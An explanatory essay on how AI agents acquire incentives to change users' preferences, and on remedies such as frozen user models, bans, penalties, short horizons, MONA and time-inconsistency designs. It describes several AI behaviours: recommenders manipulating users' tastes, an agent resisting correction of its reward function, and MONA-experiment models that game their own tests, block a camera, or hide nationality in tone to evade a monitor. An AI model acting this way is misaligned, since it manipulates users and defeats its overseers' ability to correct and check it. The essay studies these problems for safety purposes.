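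One part of the study comes close to an experiment on control incentives. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. In open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Neither change is large, but accuracy fell even though the reward model was not trained to favour falsehoods.

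The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate and it persuaded no better. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones added to the effect. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. An accurate model might then be about as persuasive as a careless one, but a reward for changing beliefs doesn't reward accuracy, so designers who exempt beliefs would have to reward it separately. Even an accurate model can leave out every fact that supports the other side.

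### Help as a side effect or on request

The argument's last step is that an agent with no reason to change people will help them less. There are two further replies to this. The first is that the agent may help them anyway. An encyclopaedia has no incentive to change its readers, but it still educates them. An agent rewarded for accurate and complete answers will inform people in much the same way. Even the agent that scores outcomes by the user's original tastes will teach astronomy if the first lesson is attractive enough.

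The reply is persuasive for informing but weaker for teaching, because the early stages of learning are often dull and worthwhile only for how they change the learner. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that makes removing the incentive safe: that the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do. If an agent's unintended influence rarely harms users because it rarely affects them, it will rarely benefit them either. Unintended influence can be both safe and beneficial only if people accept the good arguments they happen to meet and ignore the bad ones. That may be true of some people on some subjects, but it is a stronger assumption than stability.

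The other reply is that users can ask for help changing what they want. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them enjoy vegetables. If the user's tastes are the delicate state, the assistant's score can include credit for sending recipes, because the user wanted them, but not for the recipes working, because the designers compute the score as if the user's tastes had developed without the recipes. Recipes that would lead the user to enjoy vegetables therefore score no better than equally pleasant ones that would leave the user's tastes unchanged.

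Designers can fix this by rewarding the change that the user asked for, which restores a control incentive over one preference with the user's consent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests extending its model similarly, with reward functions that can rate a transition from one reward function to another. Rewarding requested changes still doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for. Charlie approves of his habits of thought, so he won't ask to change them, and a person who has never heard of astronomy won't ask for lessons in it.

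How much users lose also depends on what the agent would have done with the incentive in place. The click-maximising recommender offers astronomy only because astronomy produces more clicks. If converted panda enthusiasts clicked more than converted astronomers, it would offer pandas. It would never encourage a user to close the site and buy a telescope. When such an agent loses its control incentive, users lose only the teaching that also increased clicks. They would lose much more if the agent's reward correctly represented which changes are good for people, but nobody knows how to write that reward for a delicate state.

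### When withholding becomes obstruction

Giving less help than possible may be more than a mild fault if it keeps people from changing their values in legitimate ways. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues that preventing such change is a harm in itself. She gives the example of a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might lead them to value new things. Most people would call that society authoritarian, because it subjects its members to arbitrary power and takes away their freedom to shape their own lives.

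Ammann supports this with three familiar ideas from moral philosophy. She takes from Kant the principle that anyone who wants to protect their own ability to change should want the same for others. She follows Rawls in arguing that people who had to design a society without knowing their place in it would protect this ability for everyone. The third idea, from Mill, is that people should keep some room to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

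She also describes how an AI system could unintentionally obstruct such changes. Her account builds on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which people who express a value as a metric attend to what the metric captures and gradually stop noticing what it leaves out. A student who watches their grade average, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. AI systems can optimise for explicit values harder than people do and in more parts of life. Ammann imagines George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant optimises for the values George already has, he is less likely to come across something he would have learned to value.

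A frozen user model is an explicit record of this sort, so the worry applies to it. But an assistant that never mentions choirs doesn't stop George from joining one. Whether the omission obstructs him depends on how much of what he encounters comes through the assistant. One recommender among many sources does little damage, but a single assistant that chose his news, music and evenings out could do a lot, even with no incentive to keep him as he is.

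Some critics deny that deep values should change at all. They think the values that change are instrumental, such as opinions about how to organise society, and that a person's ultimate values are exactly those they would want to keep. If so, nothing would be lost by freezing ultimate values. This argument repeats the distinction between basic and derived preferences and has the same trouble with jazz and parenthood. It also assumes that people already know what their ultimate values are.

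Ammann's argument doesn't imply that designers should restore the incentive. She thinks AI might help people develop their values, but she sees the exploitation of people's changeable values as the more imminent threat.

### What users say they want

Some users are wary of AI influence. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in their own words how an AI model should behave. About 18% (265 people) opposed AI that tries to influence its users, and 12 people favoured it. No other trait attracted as much opposition. Some respondents wanted to make their own decisions, and others objected to bias.

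The figure is rough. The category includes complaints that models are biased, so the number of people who had persuasion in mind may be below 265. The survey didn't ask about influence directly, and the answers averaged 40 words, so we can't assume the other 82% are content with being influenced. Two human coders who sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

Other answers invite some kinds of influence. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and 23% wanted a helpful, friendly or caring AI. One respondent in that second group wanted the AI to encourage users in severe distress to seek help. Many people therefore ask for facts and a substantial minority reject influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues find that conversations full of facts influence people most.

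These wishes are compatible if people object to a system that tries to change their minds, but not to changing their minds in response to what it tells them. The definition of a control incentive makes nearly the same distinction. The survey therefore gives some support to removing the incentive, provided designers directly reward accurate and relevant answers. An assistant built this way would have a reason to give the patient the correct odds, but no reason to check that the patient had understood them unless the designers also rewarded understanding, which is a change in the patient.

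## Banning, penalising or shortening the reach of influence

An agent with a frozen user model has no incentive to change its user, but it may still do so by accident. Designers can also target influence more directly by forbidding it, penalising it, or stopping the agent from planning far enough ahead to benefit from it. A ban prevents influence but often leaves the agent with nothing useful to do. Penalties and short horizons leave the agent more freedom but allow some harmful influence.

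### How maximising Bob's satisfaction converts him

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares these remedies using the DR-MDP, the model behind the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy content. The standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the user might be in, and each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule

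$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability that action $a_t$ moves the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and the user from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The term "cognitive state" is deliberately broad. It covers anything that affects the user's ratings, including beliefs and moods.

Bob has two cognitive states, and the agent has two actions. Showing him conspiracy content makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. He rates the actions as follows:

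| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The best policy under the original Bob's ratings is never to show the content, even once Bob has come to like it, while the best policy under the converted Bob's ratings is always to show it. The paper calls cases like this, where no policy is best under both sets of ratings, normatively ambiguous.

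An obvious way to settle the matter is to let Bob rate each action as he is at that moment, and add up the ratings:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The paper calls this real-time reward. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps that count. Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

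Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$, while converting Bob at once and keeping him converted earns $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but conversion earns more over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). The agent judges Bob's satisfaction correctly throughout, and conversion raises what he gives it from 10 per step to 100.

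A defender of real-time reward might answer that if the original Bob objected strongly enough, he would have rated conversion far below −100. According to the paper, the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh the original Bob's, and the escalation would never end. Adding up the ratings also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other, which is disputed.

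### A ban leaves little to do

The strictest remedy keeps real-time reward but limits the policies that the agent may choose from:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{\text{RT}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the no-op policy. Every possible history of the user's cognitive states must be exactly as likely as it would be if the agent did nothing. The paper calls this objective constrained real-time reward.

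The ban covers accidents too, so Holtman's recommender couldn't show even one panda post, whatever its reason for choosing it.

The paper works out the best policy for five small examples. One is Bob's. In another, which has the same numbers but a happier story, Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents until she has done it. Derek wants to be a poet, and his assistant could get him to become one, but he would hate the life. A news site can show clickbait, which pleases users now and disillusions them later. The last user drinks less water than he means to, and his assistant can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration.

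| Example | Real-time reward | Ban on influence | Next step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Convert him | Do nothing | Do nothing, unless he is already converted |
| Diana | Nudge her | Do nothing | Do nothing, unless she is already energised |
| Derek | Do nothing | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| News site | Ordinary news, then clickbait at the last step | Ordinary news | Clickbait, until the user is disillusioned |
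| Water drinker | Do nothing | Do nothing | Make him anxious |

The news site must show something, so the paper treats ordinary news as its no-op. On that reading, the ban selects the no-op policy in all five examples.

This is partly because the examples are so small. In four of them the agent has only one alternative to the no-op, and in the fifth it has two. All the alternatives change the user, so the agent ends up doing nothing. An agent with thousands of possible actions would probably have some that help without changing anyone. For instance, Holtman's cat posts don't change the user's taste, so the ban allows them.

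But the ban requires the two sets of probabilities to be exactly equal. If beliefs count as part of the cognitive state, an assistant that tells someone when their train leaves breaks the rule. The paper suggests that a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change in the reward function, but that exemption works only if designers can separate beliefs from preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews the DR-MDP work, concludes that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", in which case a strict ban rules out nearly everything an assistant does.

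A ban prevents more teaching than a frozen user model does. In the astronomy example, the agent that scored by original taste still offered lessons to anyone with a more than 50% chance of clicking on the first one. An agent under the ban withholds lessons from these users too, because a lesson might give them a taste for the subject.

The ban also stops the agent from protecting people. Suppose that, without the agent, Bob has a 30% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist through his friends. An agent under the ban must leave that chance at exactly 30%, even if showing him one accurate article would lower it. The ban takes what would happen without the agent as its standard, even though that outcome may not be acceptable.

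### A price on influence

Designers who find a ban too strict can let the agent influence users but penalise it for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests this in a simulation. At each step, the recommender shows a slate (a short list of items) and the user picks one. The vector $u_t$ represents the user's preferences and the vector $x_t$ represents the chosen item. Their dot product, $u_t^{\top} x_t$, measures engagement and is larger the better the item matches the preferences.

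Real recommenders can't observe $u_t$, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer it from records of slates and choices. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. A fixed formula converts these probabilities into the probability of choosing each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the choices users actually made get high probability.

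The network can then forecast how an undeployed recommender would change its users' preferences. The researchers give the network a slate from that recommender, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add that choice to the history, and repeat. They average many such runs to produce the forecast.

To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts", meaning ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be especially harmful. They measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift by

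$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(u_t^{\pi})^{\top} x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^{\top} x_t\right].$$

This is the engagement the recommender gets from its users minus what the same items would be worth to users whose preferences had developed safely. The researchers used two safe shifts, one in which preferences stay as they began and another in which they develop as they would under random recommendations.

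In Holtman's example, five panda posts earn 2.0 real clicks on average but would earn only 0.66 if the user's taste stayed as it was, a gap of 1.34. Cat posts earn 0.97 either way. If the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda$ for each click of the gap, pandas are the better choice when $\lambda$ is below about 0.77, and cats when it is above. The threshold is the same for astronomy lessons with the same click rates, so no single $\lambda$ can discourage the panda posts and permit the lessons. Designers also still have to decide how many clicks a change of taste is worth.

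The simulated users follow a model from economics in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users' tastes there. They collected 10,000 ten-step histories and trained the user model on 7,500 of them.

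They then trained recommenders with a long horizon and with a short one, which considers only immediate reward. The penalised versions gave equal weight to real engagement and to engagement as measured under each of the two safe shifts. Up to scale, this is the same as subtracting one-third of each gap from real engagement. In the last two columns below, higher scores are safer.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
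|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, and did so by driving users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The items users ended up choosing had no value by the preferences they started with. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes in the same way, but to a lesser extent.

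The penalty largely fixed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is about 30%. It left the penalised long-horizon recommender with lower engagement than the plain short-horizon one, so the operator lost everything it had gained by planning ahead. Oddly, the penalised short-horizon recommender did better than the plain version on every measure, but this result is hard to rely on because the researchers describe that recommender's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

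In the last row, the items users chose were worth more under their initial preferences (6.21) than under their preferences at the time of choosing (5.28). The "distance" from that safe shift is therefore negative, so the recommender gets a bonus for serving users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

The penalty also doesn't remove the control incentives. The agent is still rewarded for real engagement, so it can gain by changing users' tastes or by keeping them the same. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they combine several scores partly to hedge against such flaws.

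Those results depend on full access to the simulated users, which no company has with real users. The penalty still worked when the researchers instead trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model. Judged by the users' true preferences, the three scores totalled 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

The learned model was less reliable for auditing. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It also estimated that recommender's score against random recommendations at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. A company using the model would have picked the safer of the two recommenders but badly underestimated how much the other changed people.

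The researchers built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and the experiment shows that a penalty can work under that condition. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world, which a model would need more varied data to capture. They also acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will fall on some harmless changes. The simulation included no beneficial influence, so the 30% loss doesn't include any teaching that the penalty would discourage.

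### Looking only one step ahead

An agent that counts only the next step's reward won't convert the original Bob, because at that step converting him is rated −100 and doing nothing is rated 10. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* distinguishes three effects of the horizon on influence, and only two of them are reasons to prefer a short horizon.

A short training horizon prevents an agent from learning some kinds of influence. If it takes ten steps to change someone, an agent trained on five-step episodes can't learn how. This applies equally to slow manipulation and to teaching a difficult idea.

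A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence a person, even when the agent is still able to. Changing someone often lowers the agent's reward at first, and the agent needs time to make up the loss. Converting Bob takes one step, but with a horizon of only two steps, the agent doesn't gain reward overall by converting him.

The paper proves a theorem about the opposite case, in which the horizon grows. It covers finite, deterministic problems where the user has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after the agent has changed it. Suppose the agent could earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the user. The start-up cost is fixed, while the gain accumulates at every step, so even a tiny advantage eventually outweighs a large cost.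 (Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the agent stops, but the arithmetic is similar.)

The theorem applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A long horizon gives an agent an incentive to convert Bob, but also to get a pupil through a dull first month of piano lessons, and shortening the horizon removes both incentives.

The third effect is a drawback of short horizons, which lead an agent to ignore the long-term harm of its influence. A user who clicks on a misleading headline feels cheated and trusts the site less afterwards. An agent that counts only the next click shows clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. One that plans further ahead avoids clickbait until the final step, when there are no later clicks to lose. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

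Lengthening an agent's horizon to get rid of clickbait may introduce a worse problem, such as addiction. The paper describes a hypothetical recommender that can also make people addicted to the site. Addiction takes many steps to produce, so an agent with a short horizon never discovers how to cause it, but one with a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait might. There may be no horizon that rules out both.

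Influence is sometimes the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is better only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, admittedly contrived example, influence is better at every odd horizon and at no even one.

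The last column of the table of five examples gives the results for an agent that considers only the next step. This agent shows clickbait, encourages Derek into a life he will hate and makes the water drinker anxious. It leaves Bob alone unless he is already a conspiracy theorist, in which case it keeps feeding him conspiracy content, because he rates that at 100 and silence at −100. A short horizon removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later reward, but it doesn't help people who have already changed.

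### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

A short-sighted agent is also less useful. *MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes to keep the short horizon but let an overseer do the planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets credit for a step that seems wise to the overseer, but not for what later comes of it.

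The paper proves that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate result of its action and on the two rewards for that step, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on later states and rewards too. The proof uses the graphical test for control incentives. In the diagram for a MONA agent, no path leads from the action through a later state to anything the agent maximises.

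A user's preferences next month are a later state, so the theorem covers them. It doesn't cover what happens within a single step, where the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action under review. If the overseer is the user, that means manipulating the user. The paper acknowledges that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering people's existing beliefs in a single reply.

The method was designed to prevent agents from exploiting flaws in their reward over several steps. None of the paper's three experiments measures influence on a person's preferences, but each lets the agent use an early step to corrupt a later evaluation, which is similar in structure to such influence.

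In the first experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The result held across ten repetitions.

In the second, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality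 almost never flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data released with the original experiment. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. For the MONA agent, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

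That near-perfect score depended on near-perfect approval, which the researchers computed from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, though, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizons.

In theory, the overseer's approval can restore all the planning that the short horizon removes. If that approval equals the total future reward that the best possible policy would earn after each action, the MONA agent's policy is optimal for the whole task. If the approval instead reflects what a human expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. But an agent that relies on human foresight can't be expected to find plans that humans wouldn't recognise as good. The paper's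 example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and experts at first took for a blunder.

In practice, overseers have to learn what to approve, and there is little evidence on how well this works. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid experiment with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

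Approval has to come from a prediction made without observing the consequences, even though designers might want to improve the overseer's judgement by letting it see how things turn out. When the researchers in the loan experiment based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the agent soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because the frozen copy responded to their tone.

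For influence on users, the harder problem is that an overseer's good foresight can bring back the behaviour the short horizon was meant to prevent. Suppose the overseer of Holtman's recommender accurately predicts future clicks and approves of whatever leads to more of them. A panda post then scores 0.4 for the immediate click and 1.6 for later ones, a total of 2.0. A cat post scores 0.5 for the immediate click and at most 0.8 for later ones, a total of at most 1.3. The MONA agent therefore shows pandas and shifts the user's taste towards them, as the ordinary click-maximiser does, even though by the theorem it has no control incentive on the user's later taste.

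An overseer could instead approve of astronomy lessons and disapprove of pandas. The agent would then teach astronomy even when the first lesson is dull, and it would still have no incentive of its own to change the user's later tastes. But the overseer would have to know which new tastes are good for people, and designers turned to these remedies because they couldn't specify that.

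## Plans that reverse when the user's preferences change

An assistant can also pursue whatever the user wants at the moment, and change its objective when the user's preferences change. Its objective never becomes badly outdated, as it can with a frozen user model. But the assistant may end up undoing its own earlier work, and if it can foresee this, it may have a reason to keep the user's preferences from changing.

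### The spendthrift and Ulysses

Economists first noticed this problem in people. Strotz (1956) argued in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone who chooses the best plan today generally won't follow it later if they are free to reconsider, even if their circumstances and desires develop exactly as they expected. This is called time inconsistency, and it occurs when a decision-maker abandons an earlier plan, whether their own or a predecessor's, because the objective has changed.

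Strotz traced these reversals to the way people discount the future. In an invented example, someone gives today's pleasures a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the next day's 0.4. They can have 10 units of pleasure tomorrow or 13 the day after. Today they plan to wait, because $13 \times 0.4 = 5.2$ is more than $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. When tomorrow comes, the 10 units are worth 10 and the 13 are worth only 6.5, so they take the 10. Strotz proved that people who discount by distance in time avoid such reversals only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each further period, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$.

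People who don't notice the problem become what Strotz calls spendthrifts, who always plan to start saving next month. Those who notice it can precommit, for instance by joining a savings scheme that is hard to leave, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out.

In Strotz's model, only the distance to each date changes. Hammond's *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976) considers people whose tastes change, which is closer to the position of an agent whose user changes their mind. The standard example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses him to distinguish three ways of choosing. He would most like to hear the sirens while untied and then sail home, but once he hears them he will want to stay on their island forever. He could also have his crew tie him to the mast and get home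 with some humiliation.

- A naive chooser picks the best plan without asking whether they will stick to it. Naive Ulysses sails untied and never gets home.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and picks the best outcome that those choices allow. Sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied up.
- A resolute chooser makes the best plan and then keeps to it. Resolute Ulysses would sail untied and carry on home.

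Philosophers disagree about whether resolute choice makes sense. Its defenders mostly don't apply it to people like Ulysses, whose attitudes have changed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions what it could mean to choose against everything one now prefers. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the related concern that people may be psychologically incapable of it. Engineers can avoid that obstacle by programming an agent to keep its first objective. But a resolute assistant would cause lock-in, because it would go on serving preferences its user had given up.

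### Scoring the whole future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose reward function is a program that the user can update while the agent is working. At step $k$, a standard agent tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that step, and $m$ is the last step. This has the same form as the real-time reward that made it worthwhile to convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The agent can gain by replacing the reward function with one that is easier to satisfy.

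Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a remedy for programs that can rewrite their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation. The agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

instead. Only the subscript on $\Theta$ is different: at each step, the agent scores the whole predicted future by the reward function it has now. A more generous function later on adds nothing to that score, so the agent no longer gains by installing one.

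At each step $k$, the agent scores the future with the reward function in force at that step. If the user updates the reward function between steps 4 and 5, the agent scores the future differently at step 5 than at step 4. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes rocks into a goal area for several steps, then starts removing them to make room for diamonds. Each step is the best one under the reward function in force at the time, but nobody who knew about the change would have planned the whole sequence.

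### Preventing the change or ignoring it

The agent's response to this depends on whether it takes the change into account when planning. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, if it predicts that its later actions will follow its later reward function. Judged by its current reward function, those later actions are useless or harmful, and the agent can avoid them by preventing the reward function from changing.

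In the causal influence diagram, the path runs from the agent's first action to the later reward function, then to the agent's second action, and then to a state that the first reward function scores. The agent therefore has a control incentive on its own reward function. If that function represents the user's preferences, the agent has an incentive to influence those preferences because they affect how it will act later, even after the designers have removed the direct reason for tampering. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) likens the agent's relation to its future selves to a relation with other agents. The present agent can't prefer its future preferences to its current ones, because then they would already be its current ones.

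A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and always use its current reward function. Under that assumption, changes to the function don't affect a plan's score, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent them. When the user does change the function, the agent adopts the new one and makes a new plan. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier used the same idea to design agents that don't resist interruption.

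The first agent corresponds to a sophisticated chooser. Blocking an update, like tying Ulysses to the mast, keeps a later change in preferences from reversing the current plan. The second agent, which ignores TI, corresponds more loosely to a naive chooser. Naive people have a false belief about what they will do, whereas this agent might predict the change correctly for other purposes but have an objective that doesn't use the prediction.

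Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid. The designers want diamonds and no rocks in the goal area, but the reward function starts out mistakenly rewarding rocks and not diamonds. A user standing on one square corrects the reward function when the agent walks past. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. The outcomes below follow from each agent's objective, assuming it plans optimally.

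| Agent | What it does | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both payments to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the two switches | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and leaves the switches alone | Diamonds |

The third agent does what the designers intended, partly because the user is standing on its path. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. If a switch lay on its shortest route, the agent would walk over the switch and change its own reward function by accident. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) similarly proves that agents unaware that they can modify themselves may do so by accident and then perform badly. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect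 the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Designers may make this choice without noticing. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values actions by the policy it actually follows, naturally take time inconsistency into account. Q-learning, which values actions as if the best action will always come next, may ignore it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points to the reason, which is that Q-learners don't predict how a change would affect their later policy, while the argument that agents will protect their goals assumes that they can.

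### When the reward function is a person

The results for both agents depend on assumptions about the reward function.

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world and not what the reward function will later be.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it contains no information about how the world will develop.

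With all three, a TI-considering agent's only possible control incentive on its reward function is to preserve it. With just the first two, a TI-ignoring agent has no control incentive on its reward function. It plans as if it will never see the later reward functions, so it can't plan to learn from them.

These assumptions are reasonable for a program on a server, but they fit a person's preferences badly because people act on what they want. Someone who has come to want diamonds may throw out the rocks by hand or stop using the agent, and then the preference is no longer private. Even a TI-ignoring agent that is gathering rocks therefore has a reason to keep the user fond of them, so that the user leaves them in place. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar failure, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

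Preferences also aren't always state-based. A vegetarian may want to still be one in ten years, which is a preference about a preference. And people often change their minds because they have learned something. A gardener who loses interest in planting tomatoes may have heard that frost is coming, so a TI-considering agent could have a reason to provoke a reaction just to learn from it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions often won't hold fully and recommend judging them case by case. For an assistant that serves one person all day, the privacy assumption will probably fail first.

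### Ten moves in an area that holds six

An invented example shows how wasteful the reversals can be. An agent has up to ten moves, each of which adds or removes one object. The goal area has room for six objects. At first the user values each rock in the area at +1 and each diamond at −1. After move four, these values swap. The score depends on what is in the area at the end.

The agent that ignores the change puts in four rocks, which are worth −4 under the new preference. Each of its six remaining moves adds a diamond or removes a rock, raising the score by 1, so it finishes on 2. An agent that planned for the later preference would finish with six diamonds, and one that blocked the change would finish with six rocks.

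| Agent | Score by later preference | Score by earlier preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 2 | −2 |
| Foresees it and serves the later preference | 6 | −6 |
| Blocks it | −6 | 6 |

Unlike the agent that gets 6 in the middle column, the TI-considering agent scores the outcome by the earlier preference, even though it also foresees the change. It values blocking the change at 6 and letting it happen at −2, so it would give up anything less than 8 points to block it. Foresight helps the user after the change only if the agent's objective already counts what the user will want then.

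A TI-considering agent that can't block the change starts with four rocks because this leaves its successor the most to undo. The agent that ignores the change also starts with four rocks. If the TI-considering agent could also cement each rock in place without giving anything up, it would. Its successor would then have room for only two diamonds, and the final score by the later preference would be −2 instead of 2. The agent that ignores the change has no reason to use the cement, since it doesn't expect anyone to remove the rocks.

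Scoring only the end result leaves out the user's enjoyment of the rocks while they wanted them. If the user rates the area after every move by the preference they hold at the time, the agent that ignores the change scores $1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10$ over the first four moves and −3 over the rest, for a total of 7. The best plan that anticipates the change scores 28, and it starts adding diamonds at move three, while the user still dislikes them.

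The agent that blocks the change gets the highest total on these ratings, 45, because the user keeps enjoying a growing pile of rocks. This user will never complain that anything went wrong. The score of −6 is based on a preference the user would have developed if the agent hadn't blocked the change.

### Defect or price

Decision theorists usually treat time inconsistency as a defect because others can exploit it. The classic example is the money pump, in which someone pays a fee and ends up back in an earlier position. If the user's preference flips after every move, the agent that ignores future changes adds a rock, removes it, adds another and finishes its ten moves with an empty area. Even after nine flips, it has no reason to prepare for the next. A supplier who charged for each delivery and collection, and could trigger the flips by advertising, would make money every time.

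*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that choosers are less vulnerable to such schemes if they behave as if they never revise their plans. An assistant could get this protection by ignoring its user's changes of mind, but that would be a serious drawback if most of those changes are genuine. The supplier is also exploiting the user more than the agent, since a user who shopped without an agent would buy and discard the same rocks. The agent makes this worse by acting faster and with less hesitation. A waiting period before each costly reversal would slow the losses, but the agent would spend that period serving a preference the user has dropped.

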